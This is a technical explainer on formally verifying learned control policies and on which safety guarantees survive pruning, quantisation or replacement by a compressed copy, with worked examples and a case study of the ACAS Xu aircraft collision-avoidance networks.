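# Changing a learned policy after it has been verified: which guarantees survive

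## What a verified policy guarantees, and what a later change puts at risk

In control engineering and machine learning, a policy is a function that maps the observed state of a system to an action. A learned policy is trained rather than written by hand. An algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the function, usually a neural network, until its actions score well. Researchers have trained such policies to keep drones clear of other aircraft, drive vehicles and schedule bridge repairs. A policy that scores well in training can still, on rare occasions, take a disastrous action. Researchers use formal verification, a branch of computer science, to try to prove that a given policy has a stated property, such as always braking when an obstacle is close.

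Engineers usually change a policy after verifying it. They may remove connections from the network, store its numbers with fewer bits so that it runs on a cheaper chip, or retrain it on inputs it got wrong. Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* that each of these steps creates a new network, which needs its own check. Running a verifier from scratch every time takes so much computation that developers still rely mainly on test accuracy. Whether any of the old guarantee survives depends on what the proof covered, which is often less than the word "verified" suggests.

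### Policies and the Markov chains they induce

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a starting state, a set of actions and, for each pair of state and action, a probability distribution over the next state. "Markov" means that this distribution depends only on the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each pair of state and action, and reinforcement learning methods search by trial and error for a policy with a high total reward.

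An MDP does not specify which action to take in each state. Once a policy picks one action for every state, the system moves from state to state with fixed probabilities. This random process is the Markov chain that the policy induces.

Gross (2026), in *COOL-MC*, gives a four-state MDP. State 0 has two actions. The first leads to state 1 with probability 0.7 and to state 2 with probability 0.3; the second leads to state 1 with probability 0.4 and to state 3 with probability 0.6. State 1 has a single action, which leads to state 2 with probability 0.8 and to state 3 with probability 0.2. States 2 and 3 are final, labelled "goal" and "empty" respectively. A policy that takes the first action in state 0 ends in "empty", the bad outcome, with probability 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. If the policy takes the second action instead, that probability becomes 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68, almost five times as high,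 even though the environment and the behaviour in state 1 are unchanged.

For larger chains, a program called a model checker does this arithmetic. Gross applied one to a learned policy for maintaining three bridges on a shared budget, and it computed a 3.5% chance of a safety violation over 20 years, against a theoretical minimum of 0%. The deterioration rates were invented, so the 3.5% applies only to the model. To keep the problem manageable, the model checker builds only the states that the system can reach under the policy being checked. If the policy later changes, the system may reach states that the first analysis never built.

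### Specifications and verifiers

A specification is the precise statement of the property to check. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard form for a single evaluation of a network: whenever the input lies in a set X, the output must lie in a set Y.

An example policy has two inputs, closeness to an obstacle (x) and speed (z), each on a scale from 0 to 1. It computes the score 0.9x + 0.1z and brakes when the score exceeds 0.75. The specification requires it to brake for every x in [0.8, 1] and every z in [0.5, 1]. That region contains infinitely many inputs, but checking one is enough. Both weights are positive, so the score is lowest when both inputs are lowest, at x = 0.8 and z = 0.5, where it is 0.72 + 0.05 = 0.77. Since 0.77 exceeds 0.75, the policy brakes everywhere in the region. The margin is the score for braking minus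 the highest competing score, which here is the constant 0.75, so it is at least 0.02 throughout the region.

Real networks have no such shortcut. They consist of layers of weighted sums, each followed by a simple nonlinear step, most often the rectified linear unit or ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Every ReLU splits the calculation into two cases, so a verifier that checked every combination would face up to 2⁵⁰ of them, about a quadrillion, for a network with just 50 units. Practical verifiers use branch and bound instead. They compute a quick-to-compute lower bound on the score over the whole region and, if the bound is too low to be conclusive, split the problem in two and try again on each half. This often works well, but still takes exponential time in the worst case. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism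 and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) notes, so no known method is fast on every instance.

Liu and colleagues call a verifier sound if the property holds whenever the verifier returns "holds", and complete if it never returns "unknown" and returns "violated" only when the property is violated. Many fast verifiers are sound but incomplete. Such a verifier might bound the braking score from below by 0.74 when the true minimum is 0.77, and so fail to prove a property that the policy has. An unsound verifier is much worse than an incomplete one, because it can certify a policy that does not brake.

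Soundness in this sense is a property of the algorithm, and the software that implements it can still have bugs. The annual competition for these tools gives some idea of how often this matters. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool in the July 2026 round, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 instances in the main track and had one incorrect result. NeuralSAT, in fourth place, solved 2,637 and had 94 incorrect results, and an early prototype had 955. Results counted as incorrect include claimed violations without a counterexample. The best tools are therefore very reliable, but how far a "verified" label can be trusted still depends on which tool produced it. In the longer term, the organisers aim to require verifiers to output a proof whenever they declare that a property holds.

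### One decision or a whole run

The braking specification is a single-step property, meaning that it concerns one evaluation of the policy. It does not establish that the car stops in time. On ice, a policy that always brakes at x = 0.8 may still hit the obstacle. Collision avoidance is a closed-loop property, meaning that it concerns whole runs, in which the policy's actions determine which states come next.

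*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) examines a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. A much-studied property of the system's networks requires them to command a turn when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran point out that an aircraft can still collide when its network satisfies this property, because the outcome depends on how the aircraft responds to the command and on what the network commands a second later.

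To prove a closed-loop property, a verifier has to follow the states forward. Write S₀ for the set of permitted starting states, π for the policy and g for the function that gives the next state from the present state and action. The states possible one step later are

Sₜ₊₁ = { g(s, π(s)) : s in Sₜ }

and the policy is safe up to step n if none of the sets S₀, …, Sₙ contains an unsafe state. With a neural network and nonlinear physics, computing these sets exactly is generally intractable. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes the standard way round: compute a somewhat larger set that certainly contains all the successors, then repeat from there. If even the enlarged sets avoid the unsafe states, the policy is safe. But the excess can accumulate from step to step, and after enough steps the enlarged sets may touch an unsafe state that no real run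 would reach.

This is largely why single-step methods are well ahead. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, July 2026) sorts methods by how many steps they cover, whether their guarantee is formal or probabilistic, and how strong that guarantee is. A formal guarantee holds for every input in the region, while a probabilistic one bounds or estimates the chance of a violation. Only three entries in the survey's table of tools handle multi-step properties. Only one of them gives a formal guarantee, and it relies on certificates from control theory, which are extra functions that someone must find and verify alongside the policy. Model checking of the kind Gross uses can also give closed-loop results for environments that fit into a finite MDP.

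The survey also covers newer methods that map the whole set of inputs on which a policy fails, where older ones return a single verdict. Exact methods can be much slower than approximate ones. On the VCAS benchmark, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to find the complete failing set, while a probabilistic method, RF-ProVe, covered 90.5% of it in 0.3 seconds with an error of 0.06%. Multi-step verification does not yet have standard benchmarks. Marzari and colleagues also leave open the more basic question of whether a guarantee should apply to the policy, to the policy together with one environment, or to a whole set of possible environments.

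### Proof and testing

Testing takes far less work than verification and is enough for many purposes, but it can miss failures that a verifier would catch. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) examines six policies for CartPole, a standard exercise in which a moving cart must keep a pole upright. The policies were decision trees, which are easier to verify than neural networks. All six had a near-perfect average score, yet the verifier could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps. The reward covers the safety requirement completely, since every step before a failure earns a point, so it does not explain the discrepancy.

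Some of those results could have been false alarms, because a check that uses enlarged sets of states can prove a policy safe but may also label a safe policy "unsafe". König and colleagues therefore searched for actual failures and found them for two of the policies. One of these policies failed from 12 of 100 million sampled starting states. At that rate, a test of 1,000 runs has roughly a 1 in 8,000 chance of showing any failure.

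Those twelve starts hardly matter for a toy cart, but they might matter a good deal for a policy that runs millions of times a day or that someone is searching for weak spots. A test result is an estimate for the starting states the tester happened to sample, and it does little to predict failures when the policy is used mostly from other states.

### What a proof is tied to

A proof about a policy is a theorem about a specific function, environment model, set of starting states, specification and kind of arithmetic. If any of these changes, the theorem is still about the original combination rather than the new one.

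Verifiers generally read networks in an exchange format, ONNX, so the proof is about a converted copy of the network. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) says that the conversion is largely manual and unverified, and that most publications assume a guarantee about the copy extends to the original. The network is also only part of the program that runs. Other code rescales the sensor readings before they reach the network and turns its outputs into commands, and an error in that code can make the program violate the guarantee even when the proof about the network is correct.

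*COOL-MC* (2022), the original description of Gross's software, has the user supply two models of the environment, one for training the policy and one for verifying it, and assumes no formal relation between them. A policy can therefore pass verification in an environment that differs from the one it was trained in, and both can differ from the one where it will run. Bak and Tran explicitly assume that the other aircraft flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the controlled aircraft follows every command exactly and at once. They chose these favourable conditions because they reasoned that a system should at least be safe under them.

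Two proofs of safety can cover very different sets of starting states, and this difference is easy to overlook. On a benchmark in which an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley, the proofs of König and colleagues hold from every starting position that the benchmark allows, while related earlier proofs covered only 15–30% of those positions. A guarantee also depends on the number of steps in the specification. All six CartPole policies were provably safe for the first 10 steps, the horizon of an earlier study, but two of them are certain to fail before step 200.

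At x = 0.8 and z = 0.2, the braking policy's score is 0.74 and the car does not brake. The specification allows this because it applies only from z = 0.5 upward. If someone later decides that slow approaches matter too, the existing proof will not cover them.

The arithmetic is the easiest part of a guarantee to overlook. Most verifiers assume exact real numbers, but processors round. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that a verifier can be sound for the exact network and still be unsound for the network that runs on the processor.

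### Pruning the braking policy

Pruning a network sets some of its weights to zero, which removes the corresponding connections. A common rule starts with the weights of smallest magnitude, on the reasoning that they contribute least. *Safety-Oriented Pruning and Interpretation of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) compares this rule with others.

The smallest weight in the braking policy is the 0.1 on speed. Pruning it reduces the score to 0.9x, and the lowest score in the specified region falls from 0.77 to 0.72, below the threshold of 0.75. The pruned policy brakes only when x exceeds 0.75 / 0.9, or about 0.833. For x between 0.8 and 0.833, a sixth of the region, it does not brake at any speed.

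At the corner where the policy came closest to failing, the weight added 0.05 to the score, more than the margin of 0.02. It had looked unimportant because it never adds more than 0.1 to a score that can reach 1. The original proof is still correct for 0.9x + 0.1z, but the car no longer computes that function.

A different change to the same policy preserves the property. Rounding both weights to the nearest eighth, a crude way to store them in fewer bits, gives 0.875 and 0.125. The lowest score in the region is then 0.7 + 0.0625 = 0.7625, so the policy still brakes wherever it should. The old proof does not cover this policy either, so we need the new calculation to show this. A change can therefore invalidate the proof while the property still holds, and an engineer who has only the old certificate cannot tell which of the two policies, pruned or rounded, still brakes where it should.

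In closed loop, a changed action also affects the states that follow. A car that fails to brake at x = 0.82 arrives at x = 0.9 faster than the verified car would have, perhaps in a state that no run of the verified policy ever entered. Similarly, in the four-state chain, one altered action changed the probabilities of everything after it.

There are three ways to have a guarantee after a change. The most direct is to run the full verification again on the modified policy. The second is to prove that the change is too small to matter, by bounding how far the two policies' outputs can differ and comparing that bound with the margin. However, *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) shows that finding a disagreement between two ReLU networks is NP-complete. The third is to rely on a wrapper, such as a shield that replaces unsafe actions. The wrapper's guarantee does not depend on the policy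 inside it, provided that the wrapper is provably safe and stays in place for as long as the system runs.

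## Pruning and quantising a verified control policy

A control policy often has to run quickly, and on little power, on the small processor of a robot or drone, so engineers compress it before use. Ivanov, Larionov and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Compression for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, made networks up to 400 times smaller. Researchers usually judge the compressed policy by its reward. Gangopadhyay, Dasgupta and Dey (2023), in *Safety Aware Neural Pruning for Deep Reinforcement Learning (Student Abstract)*, object that a safety violation may hardly lower the reward, and that pruning can undo the effect of safety constraints applied during training.

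### Choosing which weights to remove

Gross and Spieker use three pruning rules. Magnitude pruning removes a chosen fraction of a layer's weights, starting with the smallest in magnitude. Random pruning removes the same fraction regardless of size. Feature pruning cuts every connection leading out of one input, such as a sensor reading. The network then computes exactly what it would if that reading were always zero. Zero may be an ordinary reading. If it marks the left edge of a grid, for instance, the policy acts as if the vehicle were always at the left edge, rather than falling back on a cautious default.

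None of these rules depends on the safety property, so magnitude pruning could remove the one small weight that kept the car in the braking example within its specification.

### Recomputing the safety probability with VERINTER

Gross and Spieker's method, VERINTER (short for "verify and interpret"), measures what a given round of pruning did to safety. It needs a Markov decision process that models the environment, a trained policy, and a formula for the event of interest. The formula is in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), a language for events that unfold over time, such as "the taxi picks up a passenger and then visits a gas station". The procedure has five steps:

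1. Starting from the initial state, query the network for its action, look up which states that action can lead to, and add them with their probabilities. Repeat for every new state until no more appear. The result is the induced Markov chain, restricted to reachable states.
2. Compute the probability of the event in this chain with a model checker, Storm.
3. Prune the network.
4. Build the chain again from the initial state.
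5. Compute the probability again and compare the two numbers.

Both numbers are exact for the model, so even a difference of 0.01 is a real effect of the pruning and not sampling noise. Gross and Spieker removed one input at a time from policies for several small environments:

| Environment | Event | Input removed | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | no collision in 100 steps | x | 0.68 | 0.25 |
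| Freeway | crossing the road | px_0 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Taxi | completing two jobs | passenger_loc_x | 1 | 1 |
| Stock Market | avoiding bankruptcy | sell_price | 1 | 1 |

With the pruned policy, the taxi may take different routes and still complete both jobs every time, so the unchanged Taxi figure does not show that the policy is unchanged. The figure also does not cover other events, such as running out of fuel. Anyone who wanted to drop the passenger sensor would have to repeat the calculation for every property that matters.

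In the Taxi environment, magnitude pruning could remove more of the input layer than random pruning could before the probabilities fell. No layer was consistently the most sensitive. With about 42% of the first layer pruned, the probability of completing two jobs rose slightly, and Gross and Spieker suggest that further pruning could improve safety. The rise seems weak evidence for this, because the unpruned policy already completed both jobs with probability 1, so the rise can only be a partial recovery from a loss at lighter pruning.

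The evidence that pruning helps is better for image classifiers. Li and colleagues (2023) report in *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?* that suitable pruning raised certified accuracy on a standard image dataset by up to 8.2% after ordinary training and 24.5% after adversarial training. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a verifier can prove that no small perturbation changes the correct answer. It depends on the verifier as well as the network, so part of the gain may come from pruned networks being easier to analyse.

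VERINTER does not preserve any guarantee by itself. It computes the pruned policy's probability without using the original policy's. An engineer using this method can keep a system safe only by discarding the pruned versions whose probability has dropped too far, and each version needs a full new analysis. Pruning does not reduce the computation much, because the amount required depends mainly on how many states the policy can reach, not on how many weights it has. The method also requires a policy without memory and an environment small enough to model state by state.

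An exact probability can also miss a weakness that lies outside the model. Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, combined feature pruning with other explanation methods to study a sepsis treatment policy in a Markov decision process built from about 17,000 patient records. The policy achieved the highest survival probability possible in that model. However, it relied mostly on the doses it had already given and much less on the patient's changing condition, which Gross warns could fail beyond the training data. A pruned version that ignores some vital signs could therefore perform almost as well in the model but badly in a hospital.

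### Restoring weights until known failures disappear

Gangopadhyay and colleagues use the original policy to correct the pruned one. They first set the k% of weights with the lowest activation to zero, lowering k until the average reward over 100 runs reaches a threshold. They then look for unsafe runs with Bayesian optimisation, a search method that uses earlier test results to choose the next test. For each unsafe run, they work backwards from the end to find the last state from which the original policy would still have finished safely, and correct the pruned policy's action in that state.

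To correct it, they measure the squared difference between the two policies' actions in all such states and calculate how strongly each weight affects that difference. They restore the most influential p% of weights in each layer, increasing p until every unsafe run they found is safe. On CartPole, they removed 95% of the weights and found 37 unsafe runs. After correction, 94.6% of the weights were still zero. Compression was much lower in the other two environments, at about 39% for Lunar Lander and 42% for Bipedal Walker.

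Restoring very few weights fixed the CartPole policy, at least for the failures the search had found. Those weights also affect the policy's actions in other states, and the stopping rule does not check for new failures there. König and colleagues had a CartPole policy that failed from 12 of 100 million starting states, and a search like this might well miss such rare failures.

In 2023 Gangopadhyay and colleagues left formal verification of the compressed network to future work. Their method PruVer includes verification in pruning. Gross and Spieker describe PruVer as focused on reachability, meaning whether the system can enter particular states, whereas VERINTER computes exact probabilities for more complex PCTL properties. An engineer could combine the two approaches by restoring weights until the known failures disappear and then, if the environment is small enough to model, computing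 the remaining risk. *Pruning and Slicing Neural Networks Using Formal Verification* (2021) presents a stricter alternative, simplifying the network only where a sound verifier can prove the result equivalent to the original, exactly or within a set tolerance.

### Why more bits need not mean more safety

Quantisation usually alters every weight a little, and it also alters the arithmetic between the weights. In the common fixed-point scheme, a chip stores each number as an integer that counts steps of size 2⁻ᶠ, where f is the number of fractional bits. A weight w becomes the integer w̄ nearest to 2ᶠw. Each unit then computes

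x̄ᵢ = clamp( b̄ᵢ + trunc( 2⁻ᶠ · Σⱼ w̄ᵢⱼ x̄ⱼ ) )

where b̄ᵢ is the unit's stored constant term, trunc drops the fractional part, and clamp keeps the result between zero and a fixed maximum. The dropped fractions are a new error in every layer, on top of the rounded weights. This can matter more than the weights themselves: the braking policy survived having its weights rounded to eighths, but if the chip also holds the inputs and the score in eighths, the score at x = 0.8 and z = 0.5 comes to 5/8 and the car does not brake.

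*How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, 2020) shows that quantising a verified network with more bits does not always make it safer. The number 5/16 rounds to 1/2 with one fractional bit, to 1/4 with two and to 3/8 with three. If an action depends on whether the value exceeds an exact threshold of 0.3, the policy acts correctly with one bit, wrongly with two and correctly again with three. The error shrinks or stays the same with each added bit, but it changes direction, and near a decision boundary the direction determines whether the policy acts correctly.

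Giacobbe and colleagues also built a small network that shows the same effect for robustness, the property that no permitted perturbation of an input changes the network's answer. Around one input, the network is robust with one or three fractional bits but not with two. Around another, only the two-bit version is robust. In the example shown, the three-bit version computes the same values as the exact network, so a result proved for the exact network would be right for three bits and wrong for two.

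To see how often this matters in a trained network, they quantised a classifier of handwritten digits with 890 neurons and checked it bit by bit. The permitted perturbations changed each pixel by at most one or two grey levels. For 244 images, every version gave a result within the time limit:

| Total bits | Exact network robust, quantised network not | Quantised network robust, exact network not | Accuracy of quantised network | Median time per check |
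|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 25.0% | 3.3% | 73.4% | 18 min |
| 7 | 6.6% | 1.6% | 91.8% | 1 h 29 min |
| 8 | 2.9% | 0.4% | 92.2% | 3 h 41 min |
| 9 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 94.3% | 5 h 34 min |
| 10 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 95.5% | 8 h 58 min |

Ordinary testing would probably have exposed most of the 25% at 6 bits, because accuracy had already fallen far below the original 94.7%. But the 10-bit version was slightly more accurate than the original, and what had been proved about the exact network was still wrong for the 10-bit version on two of the 244 images. One had changed from safe to vulnerable and the other from vulnerable to safe. Some images were also safe from attack at 7 bits but vulnerable at 9 and 10.

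Accuracy was an even poorer guide in a second experiment, on a network that predicts students' mathematics scores. Giacobbe and colleagues computed the largest difference in predicted score between two students who differ only in gender. It was 15 points at 10 bits and 22 points at 6 bits, although the average test error was slightly lower at 6 bits. More bits consistently reduced the difference in this experiment, so the irregular pattern does not always occur, though it is worth checking for.

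### The cost of checking the quantised network

Giacobbe and colleagues translated the network into a formula over bit-vectors (fixed-length strings of bits) that reproduces every shift, truncation and clamp the chip performs. A solver then searches for an input that meets the specification's conditions but produces a forbidden output. If none exists, the quantised network satisfies the specification. The time per check roughly doubled with each added bit. With a larger network of 2,238 neurons, nearly every attempt succeeded only at 6 bits.

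Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, made such checks much faster. On a 6-bit digit classifier with perturbations of up to four grey levels, their method solved 54 of 97 cases, while the earlier encoding with the same type of solver solved one. Most of the gain came from computing a range for each unit's input before calling the solver. If the range showed that a unit would always output zero, or would never reach its upper limit, they removed the unnecessary cases from the formula. Without this step, the number of solved cases fell from 318 to 88. Their other two simplifications, shorter bit-vectors and fewer repeated multiplications, each changed the number of solved cases by at most three.

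They also proved that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard for specifications written as bit-vector formulas, which can refer to individual bits of the output. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Researchers generally believe that its hardest problems are harder than NP-complete ones, such as verifying an exact ReLU network, so the result seemed to show that quantisation makes verification harder in principle.

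*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) shows that the difficulty of verification depends on the type of specification and how the quantisation is given. For linear specifications, such as "the score is at least 0.75", verification is NP-complete whether the network is already quantised or the verifier receives exact weights and a separate number that sets the bit width. For bit-vector specifications, it is NP-complete if the network is already quantised, but PSPACE-hard if the bit width is given separately. In the latter case, it is PSPACE-complete for fixed-point numbers and for floating-point numbers with a fixed exponent size. For general floating-point numbers, the exact complexity is still open, somewhere between PSPACE and NEXPTIME.

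Stating the width separately matters because "1,000,000" takes only seven digits to write, but a single input of that width has a million bits, so a counterexample can be exponentially longer than the problem statement. When the weights are written out in the chip's format, an input value is no longer than a weight, and a proposed counterexample can be checked quickly by running the network. Henzinger and colleagues attribute the extra difficulty to the quantised network, while Alsmann and colleagues attribute it to the specification language. According to Alsmann and colleagues' own results, the extra difficulty requires both, plus bit widths that no controller uses.

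There is no theoretical reason to expect that verifying an 8-bit controller against a linear safety property belongs to a harder complexity class. Alsmann and colleagues also claim that sound tools are feasible "without any asymptotic overhead" compared with existing ones. That seems too strong, because one NP-complete problem may take far longer to solve in practice than another, even though each can be translated into the other in polynomial time. Henzinger and colleagues point out that the exact ReLU has two straight pieces, which suits the linear programming inside many verifiers. Rounding turns it into a staircase whose number of steps grows exponentially with the number of bits, and those techniques then work badly.

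### Quantising first and verifying the result

A controller's rounding errors affect the states it encounters next, whereas the digit classifiers make each decision separately. The thesis *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Cyber-Physical Systems under Precision Errors* identifies a gap in existing work. Closed-loop safety checks generally assume exact arithmetic, while methods that produce a fixed-point controller within a given error bound assume that the original controller has already been proved safe. Neither approach establishes whether the rounded controller is safe in closed loop.

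For small environments, the procedure in VERINTER can avoid this problem, because the model checker needs only the action chosen in each state. If the quantised network supplies those actions, using the chip's arithmetic, the resulting probability applies to the quantised policy. Gross applies a similar method to inputs in the bridge-maintenance study. This method, "feature lumping", replaces the exact values of one input with a few coarse bins, rebuilds the chain and recomputes the probability. A large change in the probability means that safety depends on precise readings of that input.

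Larger or continuous environments need a different approach, such as training a controller that is quantised from the start. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) uses controllers that divide the state space into finitely many boxes and assign one action to each. They can be trained by gradient descent and then run as exact Boolean circuits made of small lookup tables, without floating-point multiplication. In earlier tests, they performed comparably to conventional networks on demanding simulated tasks, including controlling a humanoid body.

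This design makes closed-loop verification much easier. The verifier looks up the single action for a box, whereas with a conventional network it would have to bound the outputs over a whole region of states at every step. It then computes a set containing every state the physics could produce, and possibly some it could not, and splits that set wherever it crosses into another box. The controller's part of the calculation is exact, and the verified circuit is the one that runs. A safe controller can still fail the check, but only because of the extra states included in the physics calculation.

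## Replacing a controller with a compressed copy: the ACAS Xu aircraft system

Engineers can also replace a policy with a new one trained to imitate it, rather than pruning or rounding the existing network. The most closely studied example is ACAS Xu, which steers unmanned aircraft away from other aircraft. It originally looked up each turn in a table too large for most onboard computers, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce the table. Others have since studied how this affected its safety for about a decade.

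### The table and its first copy

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) family includes Xa, for airliners and other manned aircraft, and Xu, for unmanned aircraft. Researchers compressed the part of Xu that handles horizontal turns. Once a second, this part issues one of five commands, called advisories: a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second), or "clear of conflict", which requires no turn. The advisory depends on the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

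The designers modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process and solved it by dynamic programming, which works backwards through time. The score Q(s, a) of advisory a in state s combines its immediate penalty with the expected score of the best advisory in the next state. In flight, the system finds the stored state nearest to the actual one and issues the advisory with the best score for that state.

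The complete table took up hundreds of gigabytes, and a thinned-out version with 120 million states needed over 2 GB. In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Lopez and colleagues (2016) trained a network with about 600,000 parameters on the thinned-out version. The network needs 2.4 MB, roughly a thousandth of the thinned-out table's size.

In many states the two best advisories have almost equal scores, so a small error can swap them. When Julian and colleagues trained the network to minimise squared error, it reproduced the table's turn advisories only 72–74% of the time. They increased the penalty for errors that made the best advisory look worse or another one look better, and the figure rose to 90–94%. Across all states, including the many where no turn is necessary, the network's best advisory differed from the table's 2.07% of the time.

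Julian and colleagues tested the table and the network in more than 1.5 million simulated encounters with sensor noise, weighting each encounter by how likely it was. The probability of a near mid-air collision was 1.546 × 10⁻⁴ with the table and 1.272 × 10⁻⁴ with the network, about 18% lower. The network also issued slightly fewer alerts. They think the network did better because its advisories change along smooth boundaries, while the table's nearest-entry lookup produces jagged ones. In one encounter, the network issued a turn advisory a little earlier than the table did, which prevented a collision that occurred with the table.

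On this evidence, the copy was better than the original. But an average can improve even if some encounters that used to end safely now end in a collision, and the copy gives a different advisory in about 2.5 million states (2.07% of 120 million).

Later researchers mostly studied a set of 45 smaller networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation, with nine values for the time. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compares five of these networks with the lookup table, state by state. The networks agreed with the table in 92–99% of the states where its advisory is "clear of conflict", but in only 57–70% of those where its advisory is a turn. High overall accuracy can therefore come mostly from states where no turn is advised.

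The 57–70% may overstate the damage done by compression, because some of the disagreement may come from differences between two versions of the table. Boniol and colleagues used tables with nearly 90 million states for each of the five previous advisories, while Julian and colleagues had compressed 120 million states in total. The 45 networks also came from an early prototype.

### Searching backwards from a collision

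The 45 networks became a standard benchmark for verifiers, but most of the proofs concerned single-step properties. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) noted that there was still no proof that the aircraft would avoid collision from every initial position. Existing closed-loop results covered only small sets of starting states.

Bak and Tran tried to cover all of them. They made the favourable assumptions described earlier, such as perfect sensors, and held each aircraft's speed constant. The ownship, which carries the system, flies at between 100 and 1,200 feet per second, and the intruder at between 0 and 1,200. A run starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, just outside the range at which the system becomes active. The analysis checks once a second for a collision, defined as the aircraft being within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no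 vertical separation.

Their method rounds the state before it reaches the network, at first to steps of 500 feet in position, 100 feet per second in speed and 1.5 degrees in heading. Unlike the quantisation in the previous section, this leaves the network's weights and arithmetic unchanged. Every state in the same cell of this grid now gets the same advisory, so a verifier can run the network once per cell instead of analysing its layers.

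The search then works backwards:

1. Divide all the collision states into cells. At the first grid size, counting the possible previous advisories and whether the aircraft are closing vertically, there are 1,267,200 cases.
2. For each case, compute exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. Once the advisory is fixed, the equations of motion are linear, so they can run in reverse without any approximation.
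3. Run the network on every cell that this earlier set touches, and discard the cells in which it would have issued a different advisory.
4. Repeat from whatever remains, going back one second each time.
5. If nothing remains, the rounded system cannot reach that collision. If a remaining cell lies beyond 60,760 feet, the rounded system can go from a permitted start to a collision.

When the search finds such a run, Bak and Tran replay it with the original networks and no rounding. If the aircraft still collide, the original system is unsafe. Otherwise, they make the grid finer and search again. They prove that this process eventually either shows that a rounded system is safe or finds a collision in the original one. A proof of safety covers only the system with rounding, not the original.

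The first search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and collisions also occurred with the original networks. In one run, the system ordered a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the ownship was too slow to get clear. A longer range might fix that. In a more worrying run, the ownship was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system ordered a turn back into it, causing a collision that would not have happened without the system.

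Bak and Tran also ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random simulations each under the same assumptions. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 collisions on average. With the aircraft closing vertically, there was about one collision in 21 million runs, and the ownship never flew faster than 343 feet per second in those collisions. The backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second, so someone who relied on the simulations could easily have concluded, wrongly, that faster aircraft were safe.

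Since many of the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, Bak and Tran next restricted the ownship to 1,000–1,200 feet per second. With a finer grid, they proved the rounded system safe in this range after checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. They could not have extended the range much lower, because of the collision at 964 feet per second. According to Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, the standards for ACAS X limit ground speed to 600 knots, or about 1,013 feet per second. Nearly all of the range proved safe is above that limit, so it has little practical use.

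Safety at lower speeds depends on the speeds of the two aircraft. With the ownship fixed at 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185, Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe in about a minute. An operator could install the rounding step along with the networks, and under the proofs' assumptions, they would apply to the system in use.

Bak and Tran did not run the same analysis on the table, so their result does not establish that compression caused the collisions. An aircraft following the table might also collide from some of the same starting states. The best evidence that compression caused at least one collision comes from a run lasting 159 seconds. A few seconds before the collision, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right, just as the angle to the intruder passed from −180 to 180 degrees. Both angles describe the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the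 network's input scale. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the cause. Christensen and colleagues suspect that similar jumps explain many of the errors in networks they trained, and suggest replacing each angle with its sine and cosine.

### Keeping part of the table

A year before Bak and Tran published their collisions, Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, had proposed keeping the table wherever the networks could not be trusted. They divide the states into boxes whose corners are neighbouring table entries. Before any flight, a verifier works out every advisory that the network could issue inside a box B, and tests whether

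advisories(network, B) ⊆ advisories(table, B)

where the right-hand side contains the table's advisories at the corners. If the verifier cannot confirm this, the table entries for that box go into a "safety net". In flight, a small program checks whether the current state is in one of the stored boxes. If it is, the program uses the table entry, and otherwise it runs the network.

The condition is slightly weaker than exact agreement. If one corner of a box gives strong left and another gives strong right, the network may give either one anywhere in the box and still pass. Damour and colleagues considered only aircraft without vertical separation, flying at 438 and 414 feet per second, which left 304,000 boxes to check. Christensen and colleagues report that in this setting the networks took up at least 122 MB and the stored entries less than 0.2 MB.

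Christensen and colleagues applied the idea to two simplified, open-source relatives of ACAS X: HCAS, which issues commands to turn, and VCAS, which issues commands to climb or descend. They ran each network on every point in its table instead of using a verifier, and stored a correction for each point where it was wrong. The networks were right at 99.65% of the points for HCAS and 97.77% for VCAS. The networks and stored corrections together matched the tables at every point. Less accurate networks would have done so too, but would have needed more corrections.

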